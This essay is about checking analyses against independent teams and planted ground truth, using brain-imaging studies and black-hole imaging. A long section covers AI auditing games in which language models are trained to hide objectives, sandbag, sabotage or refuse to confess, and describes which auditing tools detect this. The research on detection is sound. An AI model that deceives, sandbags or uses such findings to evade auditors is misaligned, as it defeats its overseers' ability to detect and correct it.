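Much of the disagreement arose late in the analysis. Before answering, each team calculated a map of how strongly the signal in each voxel was related to the task. For every hypothesis, a large group of teams had strongly correlated maps but still gave different answers. In one group, 38% said yes to the first hypothesis and the rest said no. For example, two teams with almost the same map might find peak values of 3.0 and 3.2 in the relevant region. If both use a cutoff of 3.1, the first team will answer no and the second will answer yes.

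Teams also used different cutoffs and drew region boundaries differently. However, when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one cutoff method and one set of boundaries to every team's maps, about as much disagreement remained. Small differences between the maps seem to have been enough to change many answers.

Comparing the maps also exposed mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams' maps were roughly the opposite of most others. Four of these teams had used models that did not properly separate the response to a possible gain from the general response to the task. Someone who read only one of these analyses would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

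Combining the maps was more informative than counting the answers. A meta-analysis of the maps supported four of the hypotheses, although most teams had said no to three of them. Four teams picked at random would all have said no about 20% to 38% of the time, depending on which of those three hypotheses they tested, so a small number of teams could easily have agreed on a wrong answer. Agreement among the four M87* teams is more impressive, because two images can differ in many more ways than two yes-or-no answers.

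Researchers were also poor at predicting what other teams would find. Before the results were public, they bet on the share of teams that would report support for each hypothesis. Those who had analyzed the data predicted 60% on average and outsiders predicted 69%, but the true average was below a third. So asking experienced colleagues whether another team would reach the same result is not a good substitute for a second analysis.

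### A language model with a hidden objective

The closest counterpart for neural networks is an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden property and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues describe the training used in that game and repeat it on another model, Llama 3.3 70B.

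Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, for example, reward models give high scores to answers that end with film recommendations. Further training then taught the model to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. In the replication, the model also exploited five biases that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

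Four human teams investigated the original model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. With only four teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The game has an advantage over the M87* exercise because the researchers knew the answer and could tell that the fourth team had failed. In the M87* exercise, nobody could check which of the four rings had the right thickness.

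The evidence on how much interpretability helped is mixed. When Anthropic later repeated the game with AI agents, it found that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning. But Marks and colleagues had trained their SAE on the documents used to plant the objective, which may have made the relevant features easier to find. An outside auditor often wouldn't have those documents.

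In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used a public SAE without this advantage. They looked at the 20 features most active at the marker where the model's answer begins. One of these was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, for example when it quoted a country's population for no reason or encouraged people to vote. In ordinary text, though, the feature responded mostly to technical and scientific content, including chemistry terms. The researchers already knew the objective when they chose this feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a blind team.

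The replication also shows that a technique that works on one model may not work on a close copy. When Marks and colleagues asked their model to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, it revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples. The same technique almost never worked on the replicated model after it was trained to conceal the biases.

### Repeating the game

Human teams can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can repeat it from the same starting point. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. The agent often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

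If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, four runs would include at least one success about 43% of the time. If Anthropic combined more than about four runs, either the agents tended to fail together or the combining step sometimes missed a correct finding. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so both success rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

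In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues ran an agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. One model had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in one run when it could only chat with the model, and in eight when it also had SAE features. SAEs gave little benefit across the models as a whole, but this case shows that agreement between runs can be misleading, because a majority vote of the chat-only runs would have cleared the model.

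Teams that expect to find something may find it where it does not exist. The 2025 game had no harmless models that could reveal such false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes another game, at the UK AI Security Institute, that included some. The auditors received five models and had to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. In the first round, they classified only one model correctly and accused all three harmless ones. After they were allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly. The opposing team had given the harmless models odd but innocent habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made them look suspicious.

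Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) set an easier task in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to evade an audit, and added two harmless models. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor reviewed the results. The human classified all five models correctly within two hours; random guessing would do this one time in 32. The agent's own reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

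The agent had usually noticed the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it combined its findings. Suppose 10 of 2,000 conversations score 10 for bad behavior and the rest average 2. The overall average is 2.04, barely higher than for a harmless model. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Averaging works badly when the evidence is strong but rare, though it worked well for the brain maps because many teams had seen the same weak signal.

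Each of these two games had a single human auditor or team, so neither shows how well independent auditors would agree. To match the M87* exercise more closely, several groups could explain the same unit or circuit in an ordinary network. They could then compare their predictions for new inputs as well as their written explanations, since two groups might describe the same behavior differently.

### Whether AI agents count as independent

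AI agents would make it much easier to assemble many teams, even if they all ran on one model. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used four language models to produce 4,946 analyses of three datasets. One dataset came from a study in which 29 human teams tested whether soccer referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The AI analysts also disagreed, even when they used the same model. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) likewise found that results differed between runs with identical settings.

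This variety doesn't make the agents independent, because the same instructions can push all of them in one direction. Bertran and colleagues encouraged some agents to search aggressively for support for the hypothesis and told others that it was implausible. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher in the first group, depending on the dataset. Only describing the hypothesis as plausible had a much smaller effect. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data.

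Agents may not be blind either. In pilot runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' agents recalled published findings from their training data instead of analyzing the dataset. The same could happen in an auditing game if a model's training data included the paper that reveals the answer. Bertran and colleagues had another AI agent screen the analyses, and it rejected a third as invalid. But this agent ran on one of the four models that had produced the analyses, so it may have missed mistakes that model tends to make.

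Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. If k analysts make errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of

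k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

fully independent analysts. The table gives this number for a typical human correlation and for the one between the three models.

| Analysts | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

At a correlation of 0.77, a hundred analysts are worth hardly more than one. The correlation could be quite different for audits than for forecasts, and more capable models have since replaced GPT-4o. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so newer models are not necessarily more independent. It also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly known connection. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* recommends using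 models from at least two providers, which is sensible but may not be enough.

Shared errors harm a majority vote more than a search that needs only one participant to find the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one tempting wrong answer, which could also mislead people working independently. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

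It may be hard to tell which model is right about a legal question, but an auditor who suspects a hidden behavior can often test for it by prompting the audited model. One correct suggestion is therefore valuable even among many wrong ones, which makes groups of similar agents useful for generating hypotheses. But if all the agents report that a model is safe, there is no suggestion to test, and the conclusion depends entirely on their not having all missed the same thing.

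Human teams have shared habits too, but they are a better check on this kind of agreement, although they need far more time. The M87* comparison took four teams seven weeks. Bertran and colleagues note that studies with many human analysts take months to years of coordination, while each of their AI analysts had at most an hour. Even the single team of auditors in the UK game needed a few hundred hours. For most claims about a network, a practical first step would be to run agents from several developers with different instructions and see which conclusions change. Separate human teams could then focus on the claims with the most serious consequences, such as a finding that a model has no hidden objective.

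## Planting a known answer

Independent teams can all make the same mistake, and nobody can inspect a black hole directly to check their images. Researchers can, however, test their method on an object they invent. They calculate the data the object would have produced, run the normal analysis on those data and compare the result with the original. This test with planted ground truth measures the image's actual error, which a good fit or agreement between teams cannot reveal. The result applies only to objects like the invented ones, so the choice of test objects is important.

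### Four invented skies

The EHT held several imaging challenges with synthetic data before its 2017 observations. *Coloring Black Holes* (2026) quotes a judge who liked most of the reconstructions of one simulated black hole but worried that the "exact intensity distribution" was "very algorithm-dependent". The first images of M87* later varied in the same way.

To test its methods for M87*, the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration chose four objects that the methods might confuse with the real one: a ring 44 microarcseconds wide, a crescent of the same size that was brightest in the south, a filled disk 70 microarcseconds wide, and two separate blobs. These look different, but their data share several features with M87's. The signal drops sharply between the shortest telescope separations and slightly longer ones, nearly vanishes at separations of about 3.4 and 8.3 billion wavelengths,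 and partly recovers in between. A method that turned all such data into a ring would do well on the ring but fail on the disk and the blobs.

The collaboration then calculated what its telescopes would have measured on each of the four days of observation, and added realistic errors. It gave each station a random phase in every scan and errors in amplitude, which were larger for the troublesome Large Millimeter Telescope. The simulation also mixed the two polarizations of the radio waves slightly, which causes errors that closure quantities do not cancel. A second simulator, which modeled the weather and the pointing of the antennas more directly, gave comparable results. This check was useful because a test can't detect errors caused by simplifications that the simulator and the imaging software share.

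The collaboration scored each reconstruction by finding how much blur would make the true image equally inaccurate. The table gives the width of that blur in microarcseconds for three imaging programs; a narrower blur means a more accurate reconstruction. The array's nominal resolution is about 25 microarcseconds.

| Program | Ring | Crescent | Disk | Two blobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP (CLEAN) | 19.4 | 19.0 | 18.5 | 19.8 |
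| eht-imaging | 9.4 | 9.3 | 18.0 | 11.3 |
| SMILI | 10.6 | 10.6 | 12.3 | 11.3 |

DIFMAP's scores are all close to 20, probably because its images had a standard blur of that width. For eht-imaging, the disk was much harder than the other shapes.

These scores somewhat overstate the programs' accuracy, because the collaboration had also used the four shapes to choose each program's settings. It therefore chose the settings again using only the ring, the crescent and the blobs. All three programs still recovered the disk, which looks like none of those shapes. This is good evidence that the settings did not force a ring onto the data.

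Leaving out one shape cannot test for anything all four have in common, though. All four had the same total brightness, fitted within 70 microarcseconds and had no details finer than about 10 microarcseconds. The collaboration also tried its final settings on a simulated black hole with finer structure. For larger sources, it relied on the fit to the data, since an image confined to too small an area would not have matched the measurements.

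The tests also showed that the array could not detect a large, faint jet. Each invented sky included one, and no reconstruction with acceptable settings recovered it. M87 has a real jet that is prominent at longer wavelengths but missing from the EHT images. Without the planted jets, someone might have mistaken its absence from those images for a finding about M87.

### A blinded test with simulated black holes

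Developers still use similar shapes. *Hierarchical Interferometric Bayesian Imaging* (2025) tests a new method on a disk, two blobs, a ring and a simulated black hole. A standard set makes methods easier to compare, but developers who know the answers can tune their methods to fit, even unintentionally.

A test that the EHT published in December 2025 avoided this problem. In *Horizon-scale variability of M87\* from 2017--2021 EHT observations*, imagers used seven methods to reconstruct images from three simulated data sets, which imitated the observations of 2017, 2018 and 2021. The imagers did not know the true images or how their colleagues had generated the data. Every method recovered the ring's diameter to within 2 microarcseconds and the direction of its brightest part to within 5 to 10 degrees. The methods disagreed more about the ring's total brightness, as the four M87* teams had.

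Six of the seven methods also tended to underestimate the average strength of the polarization across the image. With real data, where the true value is unknown, their agreement might have seemed reassuring. The range of all seven methods' estimates did include the true value, which is a good reason to report the whole range rather than the majority view.

After the imagers learned the answers, they found a bug in one method's regularizer, fixed it and ran the method again, so the paper no longer counts that method as blinded. This rule is sensible even when the correction is honest, because people search harder for bugs when a result is wrong.

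All three true images came from one simulation, which the EHT chose because it was consistent with earlier observations of M87*. The test therefore measured only how accurately the methods reconstruct a ring. The disk and the blobs were better for checking whether the methods would draw a ring that wasn't there.

### Molecules, phantoms and a gorilla

Microscopists have held similar contests for software that locates blinking molecules. For a challenge published in 2019, the organizers simulated images of molecules at known positions and compared 36 programs. They measured how far the reported positions were from the true ones, and also used the Jaccard index, which is lower when a program misses molecules or reports ones that don't exist. If there are 100 molecules and a program finds 80 of them but reports 10 that don't exist, its index is 80/110, or 0.73. A program that reports only the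 40 brightest molecules may place them more precisely, and so do better on position error, but its index is just 0.40 because it misses the other 60.

In medicine, a phantom is an object with known contents, such as a plastic cylinder with rods of different sizes, that technicians scan like a patient. The data come from a real scanner rather than a simulation, but plastic is much simpler than a body. To keep the real anatomy, researchers can instead add a false detail to a patient's scan, as Antun and colleagues did when they tested MRI and CT networks.

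A planted detail can also test the person reading the scan. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe inserted a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan and asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules. Twenty did not notice the gorilla, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Viewers may miss something in an accurate image if they are looking for something else, and the same problem appears in tests of attribution maps.

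### Artificial lesions and planted shortcuts

Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022), in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, added artificial lesions to about half of 136,080 brain scan slices. One set had soft, round lesions and the other had sharp-edged squares. Networks with five convolutional layers detected each kind with over 99% accuracy, so it is fairly clear what they had learned. Feature visualizations showed round spots for the network trained on round lesions and squares for the other, and the shapes were clear by the third layer.

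The method was much less helpful for a natural task. A similar network could tell men's brains from women's with 92% accuracy, but Eitel and colleagues could not interpret its higher-layer visualizations. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this network learned from far fewer examples and worked with three-dimensional scans. There may also be no single shape to find. The researchers also knew what to look for when they judged the lesion pictures. Asking viewers without that knowledge to guess the shape would have given stronger evidence.

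Researchers can plant a shortcut instead of the object that a network should detect. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but has nothing to do with the task. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in their training photographs against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds alone, the network chose the matching animal 97% of the time, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut.

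To test whether attribution maps revealed this, the team compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked the whole background and none of the animal. Thirteen methods had a structural similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 with the ideal map, and two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a more lenient target, which weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the background without an animal. One of the two methods that scored below 0.1 on the ideal map had the best score on the lenient target. Both targets are open to dispute, because the lenient one partly compares a method with itself and the ideal one assumes that the network uses the whole background, when it might need only a few patches of sky.

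The team also asked 54 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend networks for sale. With two kinds of map, the median rating fell from 4 for a normal network to 2 for one with a shortcut. With a third kind, Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both networks. Most people noticed that the maps of the faulty network highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but many still didn't clearly reject the network.

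These maps all came from images that contained the shortcut. A user who doesn't know about a shortcut may not have such an image or recognize its importance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the shortcut to images from other classes changed its answer to the planted class more than 85% of the time. The limit for a normal network was 10%.

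They then made three comparisons. If the user knows the shortcut, the faulty network's map should mark it. If the user has only ordinary images, the faulty network's maps should look different from a normal network's, or the user gets no warning. If a normal network receives an image with the tag, its map should not resemble the faulty network's, or the user may raise a false alarm. Attribution maps could reveal known, visible shortcuts such as the tag, but were less effective for the blur. The maps also gave false alarms, and no method tested could reliably reveal an unknown shortcut.

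A study with 200 users gave similar results. None of the methods helped people who had not been told about possible shortcuts. Only one method helped people who had been told, and only with visible shortcuts. That method measures a network's sensitivity to concepts chosen by the user. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

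Part of this failure comes from the images rather than the maps. Even a perfectly accurate map cannot mark a hospital tag in an image that has none. Finding an unknown shortcut may require a method that can generate the missing feature.

### Trojans in image classifiers

Feature visualization is one such method. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested it and other methods on trojans, which are hidden rules that someone trains into a network so that a trigger causes a wrong answer. They planted 12 trojans in a classifier with 1,000 classes. Four were triggered by a small pasted picture, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were triggered by a visual style, such as a jaguar's coat, and four by an ordinary object, such as a fork that made the network answer "cicada". The pasted pictures and styles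 caused the wrong answer 82% to 100% of the time, but the ordinary objects did so only 31% to 43% of the time.

The team first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a pasted trigger, which gave the methods a clear advantage. Most still struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the trigger. The team then tested methods that generate images by showing the results to 1,000 people, who tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method revealed the style triggers.

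How well feature visualization helped people find the trigger depended heavily on how it represented images. Visualizations built from Fourier components, as in Olah and colleagues' recipe, showed no convincing sign of success. But when a small network generated the images, visualizations of the output unit for the planted class were among the most useful. Visualizing internal units of the network being studied was less useful than visualizing its output unit.

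The trojaned network also had four secret triggers, which became part of a public competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists the guesses.

| Method | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
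| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

These guesses were open-ended, so getting all four right by luck would be almost impossible. RFLA-Gen2 trains an image generator to draw patches that cause the wrong answer, and it set a new record on the multiple-choice test. TextCAVs measures how sensitive the network is to concepts described in words. Both methods compared the network with a clean one, which an auditor may not have.

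Prototype Generation is a form of feature visualization that uses weak regularizers, meant to keep the prior from adding anything. Its developers found that maximizing the class output tended to show the class's normal features and hide the trojan, which is another weakness of looking only at a unit's peak.

### Networks built around a known circuit

In a trojan test, researchers know the trigger but not exactly how the network recognizes it. To check an account of the mechanism, they can build the mechanism themselves. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models.

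Suppose the program calculates what share of the letters so far are x. For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A transformer can do this in two steps. It writes a 1 for each x and a 0 for any other letter, then averages these numbers using one attention head, a component that gathers information from other positions. A circuit-finding method that points to a different head is wrong, and the researcher can count the connections it missed and the ones it wrongly reported.

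In compiled networks, each quantity usually has its own direction, which is much less common in trained networks. A method that depends on this property will look better than it should when tested on compiled networks. InterpBench, a 2024 collection, instead contains networks trained to follow known programs. They are trained so that swapping an internal value between two inputs changes the output as it would in the program, while swapping anything outside the circuit that implements the program has no effect. Their weights are more like those of ordinary networks, but the known answer is only reliable if this training worked well.

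Known structure can also expose problems that ordinary scores hide. In the earlier experiment with artificial data, SAEs explained most of the variance but missed nearly all the true directions. Researchers could not have counted the missing directions in a real network, because they would not know the true ones.

### Language models with planted behaviors

The 2025 auditing game used one language model with a hidden objective. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each of 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in two ways. Some models learned from conversations that showed the behavior, and others from invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, either by showing it good replies to probing questions or by showing it good replies and penalizing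 confessions.

An AI agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives some of the results. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the agent.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat and invented user messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
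| Chat and forced openings for the model's replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Five tools that use the model's activations raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model.

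Some of this was the agent's fault. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. Honesty steering often made the model admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. A more capable agent might use the same tools better, so the results measure how useful the tools were to this agent more than how much information they can provide.

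The tools may also have had an advantage on some models, because Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of those models to develop the tools. The 12 included the model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, on which SAEs had helped the agent so much.

Researchers are also using these tests on newer methods. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that makes hidden behaviors appear by briefly training a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or have examples that closely match the behavior. The paper does not yet compare this method with other ways of auditing.

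### Are planted behaviors too easy to find?

The main objection to all these tests is that planted structure may be easier to find than structure from ordinary training, or may differ from it in kind. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on a narrow topic changes a small, interpretable part of a model, while a natural problem might be spread across more of the model.

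*The Model Organism Lottery* tested this objection by planting the same behaviors in different ways. The researchers trained 61 small language models to believe false facts about baking cakes, prefer Italian food or bring up submarines in military conversations. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that the models showed the behavior about equally often. Otherwise, a model might be easier to audit just because its behavior was more obvious.

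The way a behavior was planted still strongly affected how easy it was to find. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the planted behavior 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers then trained clean models on the responses of the models with planted behaviors, a process called distillation. The distilled models behaved similarly, but the oracle identified their behavior only 16.3% of the time on average. This average was 5.6% for distilled models whose original model had learned by comparing better and worse answers. One possible reason is that ordinary planting uses oddly written training data, which leaves traces that the distilled models do not inherit.

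This is strong evidence that a high score on one set of planted models may not carry over to another. It is weaker evidence about natural behaviors, since distillation also plants the behavior. The models had only about a billion parameters, and their quirks were harmless. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also measures how much tools help an AI agent, says it is unclear whether the benefits extend to natural behaviors.

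Planted behaviors are not always easier to find than natural faults, however. The *AuditBench* models were trained to hide their behavior, which many models with natural faults would not be. Averaged across tools, success ranged from 51.3% for the easiest type of model to 22.2% for the hardest, so the difficulty depends largely on the designer's choices.

A failed test can be more informative than a successful one. If planted behaviors are easier to find than natural ones, a tool that misses them will probably miss natural ones too. But this doesn't follow if natural behaviors are of a different kind, and Casper and colleagues are cautious about reading too much into failures on their own benchmark.

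The most practical reply is to vary how the behavior is planted. *The Model Organism Lottery* recommends using several training methods and base models, including distilled ones, and matching how often the behavior appears. Mixing in unrelated training data is not enough. In eight comparisons in the paper, doing so made the oracle's task clearly harder in two and clearly easier in two, and left it about as hard in four.

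Researchers should also check what else changed in the model when they planted the behavior. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a test model should reliably show the planted behavior, keep its general abilities, and produce natural-looking text and activations. According to that paper, the 2025 auditing game and *The Model Organism Lottery* reported only how often the behavior appeared. If a model is unnatural, an auditor might succeed by noticing damage from the training, without learning anything about how to find behaviors in a normal model.

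Researchers can also withhold one type of case until the tools are final, as the EHT did with the disk. They also need models with nothing planted in them to measure false alarms. *AuditBench* requires ten guesses about every model, so the agent cannot report that a model is harmless. The agent could also make general guesses, such as flattery or too much deference, and be right about some models without any evidence.

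Suppose a team develops an auditing tool on models with behaviors planted through documents and conversations. The team then tests the finished tool on 60 new models with planted behaviors, including 20 distilled models, a type the team has not used before, and on 40 harmless models. For each model, the tool reports either a specific behavior or nothing. Whenever it reports a behavior in one of the 60, it names the right one.

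| Models | Behavior reported | Nothing reported |
|---|---|---|
| Planted through documents | 18 | 2 |
| Planted through conversations | 12 | 8 |
| Planted through distillation (withheld) | 4 | 16 |
| Nothing planted | 4 | 36 |

The detection rates for the three types of model are 90%, 60% and 20%. The overall rate is 34 out of 60, or 57%, but it depends on how many models of each type the team included. The false alarm rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%.

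Suppose the team uses the tool on 1,000 other models, of which 50 have a hidden behavior. The tool will raise about 95 false alarms among the 950 harmless models. If the hidden behaviors are as easy to find as those planted through documents, the tool will find 45 of them, and 32% of its reports will be correct. A model that it clears will have a 0.6% chance of having a hidden behavior, compared with 5% before the audit. If the behaviors are as hard to find as the distilled ones, the tool will find only 10, and about 10% of its reports will be correct. A model that it clears will still have a 4.5% chance of having a hidden behavior, so the audit will provide almost no reassurance.

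The withheld type is the better guide for behaviors nobody anticipated, but 20 models are too few for a precise estimate. Finding 4 of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 6% to 44%.

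## Varying the prior and reporting what survives

A test with a known answer can rule out bad settings, but it usually leaves many acceptable ones, and these may give different images of the real object. Readers who see only one image can't tell which of its details depend on the settings. After its blind comparison of M87* images, the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration therefore varied the settings systematically and looked for details that appeared throughout.

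### Nearly 50,000 combinations of settings

The collaboration wrote a script for each of its three imaging programs, chose a few values for each setting, and ran each script with every combination. For eht-imaging, it tried five values for the source's total brightness, three sizes for the starting image, four allowances for systematic error, and five weights for each of four regularizers. That makes 5 × 3 × 4 × 5⁴ = 37,500 combinations. The collaboration included values it expected to work badly.

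Each combination had to pass two tests. First, its images of M87* had to fit the real data, with a χ² below 2 for both closure phases and closure amplitudes on every day of observation. DIFMAP, the program that uses CLEAN, tended to fail this test until the collaboration allowed for an extra 10% error in the data. Second, it had to recover the four invented skies well enough that the equivalent blur, averaged over them, was narrower than the array's nominal resolution.

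| Program | Combinations tried | Combinations kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP | 1,008 | 30 | 3.0% |
| eht-imaging | 37,500 | 1,572 | 4.2% |
| SMILI | 10,800 | 529 | 4.9% |

The filters eliminated some values entirely, such as every total variation weight of 100 or more in eht-imaging. But every value for the total brightness survived, from 0.4 to 0.8 janskys, although the invented objects all had a brightness of 0.6. The best combinations for DIFMAP and SMILI used 0.5. A wrong value can therefore do well in such a test, perhaps because it offsets some other weakness of the method.

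The best settings for each program gave twelve images of M87*, one for each program and day. All twelve showed a ring like the one the four teams had found, again brighter in the south. The collaboration also left out the data from one site at a time. The ring survived without the data from Hawaii. It also survived without the data from the Large Millimeter Telescope, but its brighter part moved to the opposite side. Without the data from Chile or from Spain, the programs reconstructed the ring poorly.

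Many images also had three bright knots on the lower half of the ring, where the kept images differed most. A smooth crescent without knots could reproduce the difference between north and south, but it didn't fit the data as well as the images did. Adding three blobs to the crescent improved the fit, but the blobs only sometimes ended up on or near the ring. The collaboration concluded that it could neither confirm nor reject the knots.

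Most of the uncertainty came from the gaps in the data. The kept eht-imaging images predicted signals that differed by about 10% near the frequencies the array had measured, and by 100% or more far from them. For telescopes about 2 billion wavelengths apart, the choice of settings changed the predicted signal by about 50 millijanskys, while the noise for most pairs of telescopes was about 7 millijanskys. Adding telescopes in new places would therefore have improved the image more than making the existing ones more sensitive.

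### From counting images to calculating probabilities

The share of kept images that show a feature is not the probability that the feature is real. The collaboration warns that its kept sets are not probability distributions, because the grid is coarse and leaves out many possible choices. The share also depends on how the analyst spaces the grid. Suppose three smooth settings give a blob, one sparse setting gives a ring, and all four pass the filters. A quarter of the kept images show a ring. If the analyst adds six more sparse settings that also give rings and pass, the share rises to 70%, although the data haven't changed.

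Bayesian imaging replaces the count with a calculation. The analyst chooses a prior for the settings s as well as for the image I, and combines both with the data V:

p(I, s | V) ∝ p(V | I) · p(I | s) · p(s)

A program then draws many images in proportion to this probability. The share of them that show a feature estimates the feature's probability, if the priors and the noise model are right.

*Hierarchical Interferometric Bayesian Imaging* applies this method to the 2017 observations of M87* and treats the errors at each station as further unknowns. It finds larger uncertainties than the original survey for the direction and strength of the ring's asymmetry. This is probably because the survey measured how much the image changed between settings, but not how many different images were acceptable under each setting. The new method also gives the ring's width as 9.3 ± 1.3 microarcseconds,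 whereas the original analysis gave only an upper limit of 20.

The same paper shows why a single best image can mislead. The most probable image of M87* often contained false extra rings. Its χ² was only 0.4 to 0.5, compared with about 1.0 for typical images from the calculation, so it was fitting the noise.

Bayesian imaging still depends on a prior. The paper tests its width measurement on simulated rings, using one prior based on a round blob and another based on a ring. For the narrowest ring, 5.7 microarcseconds wide, the blob prior gave a width of 8.0 microarcseconds, while the ring prior gave the correct width. The ring prior also roughly halved the uncertainty in the diameter and width of M87*'s ring, but that extra precision is justified only if the source is a ring. The paper tested the ring prior on two simulated blobs, and the method recovered both correctly without forcing a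 ring onto them.

### The disputed ring around Sagittarius A*

Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the center of the Milky Way, is harder to image than M87* because it can change within tens of minutes, while an image needs about 12 hours of data, and because gas between it and the Earth scatters its radio waves. Five teams independently made images of it in 2019. According to *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023), many of these images had a ring, but some teams also got other shapes that fit the data reasonably well.

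The collaboration then ran a larger survey with seven invented objects that varied over time like the real source, three with rings and four without. It relaxed its accuracy limit slightly to keep enough combinations, which left 1,626 of 8,400 for DIFMAP, 5,594 of 112,320 for eht-imaging and 2,763 of 54,000 for SMILI. With a correction for scattering, 95% to 98% of the kept images from the main day of observation showed a ring, depending on the program. A fourth program, which used a Bayesian method, produced only rings for that day.

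The settings might have favored rings from the start, so the collaboration checked for this. Before filtering, the shares of rings were 91%, 84% and 60%, so removing the settings that did badly on the invented objects raised the shares. The collaboration also imaged an invented point-like source that it had not used to choose the settings. Only 9% of those images had a false ring, whereas 97% of the Sagittarius A* images had a ring. For a double source, fewer than 1% of the images had a false ring.

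The location of the ring's brightest part was much less certain. The kept images formed four groups, all of which fit the data. Three groups showed rings, each brightest in a different direction, and a small fourth group showed no ring. In a test with a simulated black hole, the largest group of rings sometimes had its bright side in the wrong place, so the most common image isn't necessarily the right one. The published picture averages all four groups, which hides how much they disagree. *Synthetic gravitational lens image of the Sagittarius A\* black hole* (2026), which uses this picture as its main reference, notes that the remaining ambiguity leaves several questions open.

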